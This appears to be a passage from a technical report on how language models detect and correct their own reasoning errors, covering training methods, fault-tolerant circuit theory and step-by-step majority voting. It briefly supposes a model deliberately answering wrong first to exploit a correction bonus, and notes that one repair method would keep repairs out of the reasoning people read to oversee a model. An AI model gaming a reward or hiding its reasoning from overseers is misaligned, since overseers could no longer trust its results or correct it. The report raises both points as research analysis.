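Tsui's explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning data contains almost no corrections. In most of the datasets Tsui examined that did not come from reasoning models, the median example had no words such as "Wait" or "However". In two large sets of reasoning-model output, the median example had 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Reasoning examples are also much longer, which inflates the counts, but a median of zero still suggests that ordinary fine-tuning data includes few corrections.

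All of Tsui's test items contained an error, so the results do not show how often "Wait" makes a model abandon a right answer. In use, a developer doesn't know which answers are wrong and has to prompt for a check on all of them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, measured what happens then. They had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again:

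| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Stopped once right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4, grade-school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

For the last column, the researchers used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right. Earlier studies had done the same, which explains the large gains they reported. Without that help, the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. On the common-sense questions, the wrong options were often plausible, and asking GPT-3.5 to look for problems could push it towards one of them. Rewording the request produced no gain. One review took three model calls instead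 of one, and two reviews took five.

As in the two-state model of errors and repairs, a review raises accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils, and strong models have more right answers to spoil. At GPT-4's accuracy of 95.5%, right answers outnumber wrong ones by about 21 to 1, so the review has to fix more than 21% of the wrong answers for every 1% of the right answers it spoils.

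These are 2023 models, and current ones judge their work better. But finding an error and fixing it are still separate skills. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected 26.8%, while a Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. Those correction rates fell to 15.5% and 12.8% when the models were given their own guesses about the error's location. Tyen and colleagues had found that giving models the true location helps, so a developer should pass on a location only if it comes from a reliable source.

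### Reviewing in a fresh session

In a fresh session, a model reviews its text with no record of having written it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this by having Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of its own code, documentation and presentation scripts under four conditions. Each piece contained five injected errors. The F1 score combines the share of findings that are real errors with the share of errors found.

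| Review | Injected errors found, of 5 | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, text only | 1.4 | 3.1 | 28.6% |
| Fresh session, text and original prompt | 1.1 | 3.2 | 23.8% |
| Same session, one review | 1.4 | 4.2 | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | 1.1 | 4.4 | 21.7% |

The fresh session clearly beat only the second review in the same session, and those two conditions also differed in the language of the review. In the first version of the paper, Song also reported an advantage over a single same-session review. Song dropped that claim in the revised version because the advantage appeared in only one of the runs and the records of another could not be verified.

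If models overlooked errors mainly because the text was their own, a fresh session should have helped more. Perhaps it didn't because a request for a review starts a new turn even in the old session. However, Song tested only one model, and the weaker models in Tsui's study might benefit more from a fresh session.

About two in three findings from the fresh session were false alarms. The true share may be lower, because the scoring software counted every finding that didn't match an injected error as false, including any real mistakes Claude had made when writing the text. The session also missed most of the injected errors, and a system that acted on every finding would change a good deal of correct text. Running the extra session takes little compute, but a person or another system has to check its findings.

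### Fine-tuning on corrections

If models fail to correct themselves because they have seen few corrections, training on some should help. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short chains of thought written by reasoning models. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. The average blind spot fell by 76.0%. When the model's own turn contained an error in a grade-school math problem, it succeeded 36.3% of the time, up from 1.9% before fine-tuning. Over 98% of the chains were not about mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of reconsidering.

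The fine-tuned model also got worse at correcting the user's errors on two of the three sets. On grade-school problems, its success rate fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, a drop that would shrink the blind spot even if self-correction didn't improve. Had the rate stayed at 65.2%, the remaining blind spot on this set would have been 44%, not the reported 35%. The blind spot was 97% before fine-tuning, so most of the reduction comes from better self-correction.

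Tsui measured this on injected errors. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* that training a model to correct injected errors may not teach it to correct the errors it makes naturally. They trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small sudoku puzzles. They inserted one to four wrong steps into a fifth of the training chains, and followed each wrong step with an admission of the mistake and the correct step. The training rewarded the models only for producing the admissions and corrections, not the wrong steps.

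The models learned to catch errors like the injected ones. On sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of these, but only 8% of the natural errors made by a version of itself trained on clean chains. For Gemma 3 on multiplication, the figures were 83% and 20%. Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of the natural errors on multiplication, but it corrected only 40% and often wrote the same wrong step again. Accuracy rose by about 10% for two models on sudoku and hardly at all elsewhere.

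To test whether injected errors looked different from natural ones in multiplication, Wu and colleagues drew 10,000 injected errors at each point where a model had gone wrong. At least 95% of the natural errors appeared among them, digit for digit. But the two kinds of error occurred in different contexts. An injector puts a wrong carry at a random place, while a model goes wrong where its own calculation fails, and it may fail there again when it checks.

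### Pretraining on mistakes and retractions

Another option is to include corrections in the training data from the start. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on artificial word problems in which each quantity depends on others. The usual mistake on such problems is to start calculating a quantity before working out the values it depends on. At each step of the training solutions, there was a set probability that the researchers would insert a quantity that couldn't be calculated yet, followed by a token retracting it.

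On the hardest problems in one set, accuracy rose from 78% to 94% when the probability of inserting a mistake into the training data was 50%. The comparison models trained on the same number of tokens without mistakes, so they saw more problems. Excluding the wrong steps from the training loss made little difference.

Models trained this way rarely made mistakes just to retract them. With an insertion probability of 20%, they retracted fewer than 0.3 steps per problem on average. At 50%, they retracted two to four, which made their output noticeably longer. The models rarely calculated quantities they did not need.

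Ye and colleagues also tried a method that needed less compute. They used a simple classifier that could predict from a model's activations, with 99% accuracy, whether a quantity was ready to calculate. When the classifier signalled a mistake, the software went back one sentence and had the model try again. On another set of hard problems, this raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%, compared with 95% for pretraining on retractions. The classifier detected only about 60% of real mistakes just after the model made them.

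LoRA fine-tuning on the same retractions didn't teach the skill to a model trained only on error-free solutions. Training all the weights did, but it took as much computation as pretraining. Tsui's success with LoRA need not contradict this. Llama had been trained on a large amount of ordinary text, where people sometimes correct themselves, and it could already correct a user's errors. Fine-tuning may have made an existing ability easier to trigger, whereas the models that Ye and colleagues trained had no such ability.

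The main limitation is the narrow task, which has one type of mistake and no difficult arithmetic. Real solutions also don't come with labelled mistakes, so the researchers instead inserted a later step of the same solution too early and then retracted it. This worked nearly as well and does not require software to interpret the solution.

### Reinforcement learning on second attempts

Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch between injected and natural errors by training the model to correct mistakes it has just made. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called SCoRe. The model solves a problem, is asked to correct any error there might be, and solves it again without being told whether the first answer was right.

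Fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples of successful corrections taught it to correct the mistakes in a fixed collection, but made it worse at correcting new mistakes of its own and reluctant to change anything. Plain reinforcement learning led to the same reluctance, because a model can earn the full reward by giving its best answer first and then repeating it.

SCoRe trains in two stages to prevent this. In the first, it rewards only the second answer and penalises any change in how the model writes its first one, so the model can improve only by revising. In the second stage, it rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress:

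bonus = α × (reward for second answer − reward for first answer).

A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. With α = 2, turning a wrong answer into a right one earns a total of 3, giving two right answers earns 2, and spoiling a right answer costs 1. In principle, a model could exploit this by starting with a deliberate mistake. The results on competition mathematics show no sign of that, since first answers improved too:

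| | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong turned right | Right turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Fine-tuned on corrections | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

On mathematics problems, SCoRe raised the accuracy of second answers by 23 points. Of these, 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, 7.4 from better first answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. So in mathematics, SCoRe mostly taught the model when to leave an answer alone. It helped more with fixing errors in programming, where, after SCoRe training, a second attempt raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success rate from 52.4% to 64.6%.

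In the programming tests, a model fine-tuned on corrections repaired 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, close to SCoRe's 60.6%, but its accuracy fell by 1.8 points when it revised its own programs. Testing only on another model's errors would have made the two methods look equally good.

Writing a second full answer roughly doubles the output, but it can be a better use of computation than sampling more answers. With 32 solutions generated per problem, voting over 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while correcting each of 16 answers once and then voting raised it by 10.5. Kumar and colleagues trained only a single round of correction, so later rounds may help less.

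Later work has changed several parts of the method. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes two successors from 2025: S²R, which trains checking and correcting separately, and ReVISE, which trains the model to verify its own answers but can become unstable over repeated revisions. *MM-ReCoder* (2026), which turns charts into code, begins by training the model on many second attempts that share the same first attempt. As the model improves, its first attempts leave subtler faults for the second attempts to correct.

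Reinforcement learning needs successful corrections to reward, and these can be scarce. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) reports that models seldom turn a wrong answer into a right one during ordinary training, and creates more such examples by pairing separate attempts. The model must also be able to solve the problem. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that models that reasoned poorly in Korean did not learn to correct themselves in that language through reinforcement learning.

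### Corrupting the model's internal state

The last remedy trains a model to repair values it never writes down. Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, built a model that runs the same block of layers repeatedly. It fills in a network of quantities, some given and the rest calculated from others by addition, subtraction or multiplication. On each pass, it calculates the quantities that depend only on those already known. Between passes, it rounds its internal state to discrete symbols, such as whole numbers from 0 to 22, which stops small inaccuracies from building up.

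During training, the researchers occasionally replaced some of the stored values with random ones, so the model had to restore them on the next pass while continuing the rest of the calculation. The model trained on networks of up to 32 quantities and still solved nearly all networks of 128, with a network counted as failed if any value was wrong. Ordinary chain-of-thought training worked well up to about 40 quantities, but accuracy fell quickly on larger networks. Rounding and supervising every pass had already produced much of the gain, and the corruption training increased it.

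Random corruption helped here, although random injected errors did little in Wu and colleagues' experiments. The difference may be due to what the training rewards. Altabaa and colleagues scored every value computed so far on every pass, so training encouraged the model to keep recalculating old values. A language model normally moves on after writing a wrong step.

Repair needed more layers in the repeated block, so each pass took more compute. Training also requires the correct value of every intermediate quantity. These values are easy to generate for artificial arithmetic but hard to obtain for most real problems. Nobody has shown that the method works in a large language model. If it did, the repairs would not appear in the chain of thought that people read to oversee the model.

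### How many flawed chains training data can contain

All these training methods expose a model to wrong steps, and collections of model-written chains contain many more that nobody has marked. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, tested how much of this a small model tolerates. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on chains by a larger Gemma model, replacing some of the chains that reached the right answer with deliberately bad ones full of invented formulas and false lemmas. The table shows the accuracy on 500 competition problems:

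| Training chains | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All with right answers | 23% |
| 25% deliberately flawed | 18% |
| 50% deliberately flawed | 14% |
| 75% deliberately flawed | 12% |
| All deliberately flawed | 8% |
| All with naturally wrong answers | 19% |
| Written by humans, all correct | 17% |

Even with only a quarter of the chains flawed, accuracy was 5 points lower, although with 500 problems a gap that size is close to the margin of error. The researchers describe the model as tolerant of errors at this level because it still matched one trained on correct human solutions. They attribute this to style, since the larger Gemma's chains resemble what the small model would write and are easier for it to learn from.

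Training on naturally wrong chains did far less harm than training on deliberately flawed ones, even when every chain ended in a wrong answer. Many of the naturally wrong chains took a sound approach but contained a slip, so the model could still learn from the other steps. The harm depends on the task, though. On a number puzzle that requires an exact sequence of operations, the same small model scored 16% after training on wrong chains and 36% after training on right ones.

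A right answer doesn't guarantee a sound chain either. The researchers read ten of the larger Gemma's chains with right answers and found four fundamentally flawed. One counted the same course choices twice and happened to reach the correct total. Filtering by the final answer therefore leaves some bad reasoning in the data and throws away some good steps.

The flawed chains in this experiment contained no retractions. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, a model still improved when trained on solutions with a mistake at about half of the steps, because each mistake came with a retraction. Someone preparing training data should therefore worry less about how many steps are wrong than about whether later steps use them.

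## What the theory of fault-tolerant computation says about redundancy

Training can make wrong steps rarer, but it can't eliminate them. John von Neumann (1952) showed in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* that a machine whose parts sometimes fail at random can still compute reliably if the parts fail rarely enough and the machine has redundancy, meaning that it computes or stores the same thing more than once so that it can detect or outvote errors. Later work established how much failure any design can tolerate. These theorems concern idealised circuits whose parts fail independently, so most of them apply to chains of thought only by analogy.

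### A single line forgets its input

Suppose a machine stores a 0 or a 1 by copying it from part to part, and each copy flips the value with probability e. If the value is right with probability 1/2 + d, one more copy reduces the lead over guessing from d to (1 − 2e)d. A value that starts out right is therefore still right after n copies with probability

(1 + (1 − 2e)^n) / 2.

At e = 0.01, the value is right 91% of the time after 10 copies, 57% after 100 and practically 50% after 1,000. This is the two-state model of errors and repairs with r = e, because a second flip restores the right value. If the value could be any of ten digits and each error were equally likely to produce any of the other nine, accidental repair would be rarer, and the value would be right 39% of the time after 100 copies, close to the 37% that p^n gives.

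This loss occurs in any single line of parts, whichever parts are chosen. Sun (2025) explains in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* that a part that flips its output with probability e passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2e)² of the information it receives about the input. At e = 0.01, at most 1.8% of the information in the original bit is left after 100 parts. A circuit can compensate only by sending the information along several paths.

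### Votes by parts that also fail

Von Neumann combined the paths with majority gates. A gate computes one output from a few inputs, and a majority gate outputs the value that at least two of its three inputs share. Suppose each input is wrong with probability x, independently of the others. At least two are wrong with probability 3x²(1 − x) + x³, or 3x² − 2x³. The gate itself outputs the opposite of the majority with probability e. The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate fails:

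x' = e + (1 − 2e)(3x² − 2x³).

Feeding the outputs into further layers of majority gates repeats the calculation. Starting from x = 0.1, the error rate goes as follows:

| Layers of votes | Gates fail 1% of the time | Gates fail 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 3.7% | 21.7% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 27.2% |
| 5 | 1.03% | 35.8% |
| 20 | 1.03% | 47.4% |

The error rate settles just above that of a single gate when the better gates are used, but with the worse ones it gradually rises to 50%, at which point the value is lost.

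To find the boundary between the two cases, write x as 1/2 − d, where d is again the lead over guessing. The formula becomes

d' = (1 − 2e)(3d/2 − 2d³).

The vote multiplies a small lead by 3/2, and the gate's failures, which occur at rate e, multiply it by 1 − 2e. The lead survives only if the product of these factors exceeds 1, which requires e < 1/6. Just below that limit, very little of the lead survives, and at e = 0.15 the error rate settles at 31%.

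### How much failure any design can tolerate

Majority gates only preserve a value. When a gate computes something new from different inputs, one wrong input can spoil the result, so errors accumulate. Von Neumann therefore alternated layers that compute with layers that vote, and proved that this works if each gate fails less than 0.73% of the time. Keeping the final error rate at 2% requires gates that fail at most 0.41% of the time.

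Hajek and Weller's *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* (1991) raised the limit for computation to 1/6 and proved that it can go no higher. The result covers formulas, circuits in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate. Above the limit, no three-input gate can preserve a bit better than a majority gate. Only a limited number of inputs can enter a formula close to its output, so if a function depends on enough inputs, at least one must pass through many gates, and its influence fades.

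For the positive half of the result, Hajek and Weller assumed that every gate fails with exactly the same known probability. If some gates may fail less often, their paper gives a proven guarantee only up to a failure probability of about 8.4%. "Reliable" here means only that the output beats guessing by a fixed margin, however large the computation is.

Pippenger (1988), in *Reliable Computation by Formulas in the Presence of Noise*, had given the first proof that formulas have a limit below 50%. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, found the exact limit for any odd number of inputs, and Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, found it for two. For circuits in general, Evans and Schulman had earlier proved a weaker result, that computation is impossible above 1/2 − 1/(2√k), where k is the number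 of inputs per gate:

| Inputs per gate | Exact limit for formulas | Impossible for any circuit above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 21.1% |
| 5 | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| 7 | 27.1% | 31.1% |

### What reliability costs

The recursion for x holds only if the three inputs fail independently, so each input needs its own copy of all the circuitry before it. Von Neumann's first construction therefore roughly triples in size with each extra layer. At 20 layers it needs about 3.5 billion gates, and he called the procedure impractical.

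Von Neumann's second design, multiplexing, carries each value on a bundle of lines and reads it as a 1 if nearly all the lines carry one. Some gates compute with whole bundles, while others take votes within a bundle to restore agreement. The design also shuffles the lines between votes, because lines that come from the same gate are wrong together. With wide enough bundles, the chance that a whole bundle is wrong can be far smaller than the error rate of a single gate.

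According to *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2023), making a circuit of N gates tolerate noise multiplies the number of gates by a factor that grows only with log(N/δ), where δ is the error rate allowed for the whole computation. Some functions need at least a logarithmic increase. *Reliable computation with noisy circuits and decision trees* (Reischuk and Schmeltz, 1991) proved that if a function has n inputs that can each change the result, a noisy circuit needs on the order of n log n gates. Without noise, about n gates can be enough, for example to tell whether the number of 1s is odd.

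Redundancy also slows computation. Hajek and Weller calculate that if gates fail once in every 1,000 uses, a circuit can compute reliably with about 31% of its layers devoted to correction. The best lower bound they knew of was 0.2%, so the true minimum could be far below 31%.

### Random and malicious faults

Unlike a random fault, an attacker chooses which copies to corrupt and what they report. Probabilities are then little help, so the designer has to assume a maximum number of bad copies, f. If a trusted program collects the answers, 2f + 1 copies (three for one bad copy, five for two) are enough to outvote the bad ones, because the f + 1 good copies still form a majority.

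Without a trusted program, the copies have to agree among themselves, and a bad copy can send different values to different copies. Suppose A receives "54" from B, while C reports that B sent "56". A can't tell whether B or C is bad. Lamport, Shostak and Pease analysed this problem in 1982. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) recounts that tolerating f bad copies of this kind takes 3f + 1 copies in total, so tolerating one takes four. This count applies when a copy can't prove what another copy sent it.

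Patel and colleagues use 2f + 1 for language models because they treat a wrong answer like a crash, although a wrong answer counts as a vote and a crashed machine doesn't cast one. The number is still right for their purpose if ordinary software counts the votes and no attacker can alter it. If models debate and settle the answer among themselves, 3f + 1 is safer.

Circuits can also withstand a limited number of malicious internal faults. *Formulas Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors* considers faults in which a gate outputs one of its inputs unchanged. It describes how to rebuild a balanced formula of depth d, which has two kinds of gate, so that it tolerates f faulty gates of each kind on every path. The rebuilt formula has depth at most 4d + 10f, so a 10-layer formula would need up to 50 layers to tolerate one faulty gate of each kind per path.

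### One line, parallel derivations and stages

In a chain of thought, each step corresponds to a gate, and the context corresponds to the wires that carry earlier results to it. A checker, whether it counts votes or judges a step, is another gate that can fail. The table compares several arrangements for a 100-step problem in which each step is wrong 1% of the time. It assumes that errors are independent, the model never repairs them, wrong results always agree with each other, and the final vote count is correct.

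| Arrangement | Right answer |
|---|---|
| One line of steps | 37% |
| Three separate derivations, compared at the end | 30% |
| Three samples of each stage of 10 steps, perfect vote after each stage | 77% |
| Three samples of each step, perfect vote after each step | 97% |
| The same, but a single voter that is wrong 1% of the time | 36% |
| Three lines, with three separate voters, each wrong 1% of the time | 89% |
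| Five lines, with five such voters | 99% |

Voting only at the end makes a wrong answer more likely here, because each derivation is by then more likely to be wrong than right, and a vote amplifies whichever result is more common. Voting at checkpoints works better because it corrects errors while most copies are still right.

The last three rows show the effect of an unreliable voter. If one voter passes on a single result, its mistakes replace those of the steps, and the redundancy doesn't help. With three lines and three voters, a voter's mistake affects only one line, and the next vote can remove it. But all three voters read the same lines, so if two lines are wrong at once, the error becomes permanent, though this happens less often with more lines.

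Sun's analysis covers both kinds of mistake a checker can make when it judges a single result. If the checker flags correct steps with probability a and misses wrong steps with probability b, its verdict carries no information when a + b = 1. A checker that misses 70% of wrong steps and flags 30% of correct ones is therefore useless. One that misses 30% and flags 10% passes on at most 39% of the information about whether a step is correct.

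### Theorems about chains of thought

Guo proves a theorem about voting within a chain of thought, again modeling it as a Markov chain in which any error makes the answer wrong. At each step, the system samples several possible next steps from the same point and continues with the most common one. If the per-step error rate is 5% and at most 10% of answers may be wrong, a chain without voting can have two steps. The theorem guarantees the same target for chains of up to 13 steps with three samples per step, and up to 80 with five.

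The proof assumes that the vote never fails. If the vote after each step also failed 5% of the time, the safe length with three samples would fall to one step, which is worse than no voting. The proof also assumes that the samples are independent. In Guo's example of a 12-step legal question with a 3% error rate per step, the theorem limits the share of wrong answers to 3.2%, but the measured share was about 4.7%. At least one assumption therefore failed, and Guo attributes the gap to correlation between the samples.

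Patel and colleagues prove a similar result for tasks divided among several models. If each call is wrong 5% of the time, a majority vote of five calls is wrong 0.12% of the time, and a majority vote of 13 is wrong about once in a million. The theorem assumes that errors are independent, which they justify by using different random seeds and sampling temperatures. It also assumes that a call is right more than half the time on every subtask.

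Both results are theorems about mathematical models of reasoning. How well they predict a language model's behavior depends on how closely its errors match the theorems' assumptions.

### Correlated errors and uneven difficulty

Once the question and the preceding text are fixed, samples drawn from one model with different random seeds are independent, but the step is equally hard for all of them. Suppose a model has an error rate of 1.5% on 95% of steps and 70% on the other 5%, and its errors on any given hard step always produce the same wrong result. Its average error rate is about 5%. A majority vote of five samples gets almost all the easy steps right but is wrong on 84% of the hard ones, so the overall error rate falls only to 4.2%, compared with 0.12% if every step had the same 5% error rate. Adding more votes would raise the error rate on the hard steps further.

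Across a whole task, the samples' errors look correlated because the samples tend to fail on the same steps. Using different models helps only if they tend to fail on different steps. A developer should therefore measure how often samples share a wrong result before relying on the formula for independent votes.

A computation can tolerate more errors in some kinds of step if the other kinds are reliable. In circuits with two-input gates, the limit on the error rate per gate is 8.9% if every gate can fail. *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* (2018) establishes a limit of 1/6 for AND gates when XOR gates never fail. By analogy, a calculator that does all the arithmetic could let a system tolerate more errors in its other steps, although the 1/6 limit would not carry over.

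### More than two possible answers

Most results about circuits concern values of 0 or 1, so all the wrong votes agree. A mathematical answer can be wrong in many ways, which can split the wrong votes. If no two wrong answers match, two right derivations are enough to win the vote. Each derivation of the 100-step problem is right only 37% of the time, but ten derivations would include at least two right ones 93% of the time.

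Tan and colleagues prove a version of this for circuits. If there are q possible values and errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, the tolerable error rate approaches (q − 1)/q as each vote takes more inputs. For ten values, that limit is 90%. Three-input votes don't have this advantage, because there is no winner when all three inputs differ.

Adding a third value that means "error" also raised the tolerable error rate for two-input gates from 8.9% to 1/6. A gate that receives one good input and one error signal can use the good input, but when two ordinary values conflict, nothing indicates which is correct. The analogous design for reasoning would let a step report that it has no reliable result instead of always giving one. This would help only if the model's reports of failure were accurate.

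### A question that the model can reread

Stored information in von Neumann's circuits decays unless the machine keeps restoring it. Gács (1986) concludes that a computer made entirely of unreliable parts must therefore do a great deal of work in parallel. A language model's text does not decay this way, because the software keeps the question and every earlier step exactly as written. Copying can also be very reliable, as Serval's untouched counter showed. Errors arise mainly when the model reads the text and computes the next step.

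*Self correcting two dimensional arrays* (Gács, 1989) describes a closer classical parallel, a problem posed by Manuel Blum. Blum asked whether a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, could compute reliably if faults affected only its internal state and not the tape. Gács considered the problem very challenging. Like a language model writing a chain of thought, the machine can reread its input, but it may also write a wrong symbol, which then stays on the tape.

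The circuit theorems allow some rereading. Hajek and Weller let a formula read each input without error in any number of places, and the limit of 1/6 still holds. Their proof depends on each gate having only three inputs, so most inputs to a large problem have to enter far from the output. A language model can draw on the entire question at every step, so the proof doesn't establish a limit of 1/6 for chains of thought.

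Rereading the question is less useful for correcting values that took many steps to derive. A model can recompute 14 × 3 from the buttons problem in one step, so it can correct an error in that product. If a value took 200 steps to derive, the model has to repeat all 200 after rereading, with the same chance of error at each one. Redundancy is therefore most useful for intermediate results that took many steps to derive and that many later steps use.

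## Voting on steps and checking them in practice

The simplest way to add redundancy to a language model is to have it solve the same problem several times and keep the most common answer. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced this method, called self-consistency, in 2022. According to Patel and colleagues, it raised accuracy by 17.9 points on grade-school mathematics and 12.2 points on algebra problems. The method compares only final answers, so it doesn't require a definition of a step.

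This rarely helps on long problems, because almost every attempt contains an error by the end. The alternative is to vote on each step.

### One call per step

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from the first of three pegs to the third. The player moves one disk at a time and can't put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

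The MAKER system makes a separate model call for every move. Each prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a fixed procedure, but no earlier history. Under the procedure, the model should move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it. Otherwise, the model should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. The model reasons briefly, then writes the move and the new position, which the software passes to the next call.

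At each step, MAKER samples replies until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. It discards replies that are too long or badly formatted.

To see how reliable this is, suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that all the wrong votes go to the same alternative. If the right answer wins with w votes, the other has w − k, and that sequence of votes has probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w − k). Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − p)^w × p^(w − k). The first is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. Since this holds for every winning sequence,

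P(step correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Raising this to the power 1,048,575 gives the chance of a perfect run. At p = 0.999, the results are:

| Required lead k | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Practically nil |
| 2 | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3 and GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training. MAKER got all 1,048,575 moves right. A simpler rule that picks the first answer to get three votes would also have succeeded.

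### Longer tasks and longer calls

At p = 0.999, each extra vote of lead makes a wrong decision about 1,000 times rarer. A task 1,000 times as long therefore needs a lead of only one more vote to be as reliable. In general, the lead needed for an overall success rate t over s steps is

k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p),

rounded up, which grows with the logarithm of s. For the 20-disk puzzle and t = 0.95, k is 3 at p = 0.999, 4 at p = 0.99 and 8 at p = 0.9. Each step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes on average, so at p = 0.999 and k = 3 the whole run should take about 3.15 million. The votes on a step can run in parallel, but the steps can't.

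The cost rises much faster if each call covers several steps. Two replies count as the same vote only if they match on every step, and if p is the chance of getting one step right, the chance of getting all m right is p^m. For a fixed lead, the expected cost is proportional to 1/p^(m − 1). At p = 0.99, using 10-step calls costs 9% more than using one-step calls, 100-step calls cost 2.7 times as much, and 1,000-step calls about 23,000 times as much. These figures are optimistic because the formula still assumes only one possible wrong answer, whereas long replies can go wrong in many ways.

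### Why the puzzle suited voting

The prompt included the method for solving the puzzle, so the MAKER experiment tested only whether the model could carry out a known plan. The position fits in a few short lists of numbers and contains everything the next call needs. Every step has one right answer, and software can check whether two replies are identical. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle without a language model, but they chose the puzzle to measure reliability.

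Few real tasks have all these features. In preliminary experiments, a version of MAKER that also voted on how to split up a problem multiplied five-digit numbers without error and reached 95% accuracy on six-digit numbers. This version did not need a plan supplied in advance, but its answers were still exact numbers.

Answers in prose are harder to count. Patel and colleagues group them by similarity of meaning, but this could put conflicting answers in the same group, because sentences like "Mark has 54 buttons" and "Mark has 56 buttons" are nearly identical.

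Voting also requires the right answer to be the most likely one at every step. If a model gets one step right only 60% of the time, voting until one answer leads by three votes raises that to 77%, which caps the success rate of the whole run. At 40%, the same vote lowers the chance of a right answer to 23%. The hardest positions in Pushkin and Abbé's checkers puzzle were of this kind.

### Voters that make the same mistake

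Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini answer the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice. It got no step wrong both times, which they took as a sign that errors were unrelated. But that result is compatible with the model getting up to about 3 in 10,000 steps wrong both times, or about 315 steps in the full puzzle.

The full run allowed a better measurement, a count of collisions, which are steps where the first two votes were both wrong. If every step had the same error rate of about 1 in 1,000, only one or two collisions would be expected. There were many more when MAKER accepted long replies, especially if software also repaired badly formatted ones. So some steps were much harder than others.

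Discarding suspicious replies reduced the collisions. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. These long replies were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but they tended to come from the same confusing positions, where several of them could outvote a correct reply. In one, the model mistook a covered disk for one it could move, found three legal moves instead of the one described in the instructions, and repeated its reasoning until it reached the 2,048-token limit.

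The hardest step took 18 votes. The right move put disk 2 on disk 13. The wrong replies moved disk 13 onto a peg whose top disk was disk 2, apparently because the model had confused the bottom of that stack with the top. The right answer eventually won, but the formula assumes that p is the same at every step, which is clearly false for a step like this.

On the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues sampled several answers per turn from Gemma 3 12B without a chain of thought and took the majority answer. Together, the samples used about as many tokens as one answer with a chain of thought. The majority answer was only slightly more accurate than a single sample, and far less accurate than an answer with a chain of thought.

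The difference from MAKER probably has two causes, though nobody has tested them separately. Gemma's voters had to give the total without writing out any working, so most of them could fail in the same way on a hard addition, and taking more samples would not give the model more room to do the calculation. The voters also all read the same history of earlier totals, including any mistakes, while MAKER's voters saw only the latest position.

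If that shared text is wrong, every vote can go to the same wrong value. With Serval's altered counter, three copies of the model would probably all have added 1 to the wrong number. MAKER has the same weakness. Its software rejected positions in which a disk was missing or appeared twice, but any other wrong position that won a vote would have become the starting point for every later call.

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models majority voting with nine voters and a hidden fault that sometimes affects all of them. If each voter is normally wrong 5% of the time, but the fault raises that to 90% in 1% of cases, the majority is wrong about 1% of the time, compared with 0.003% without the fault. Adding voters can't bring the majority's error rate below 1%.

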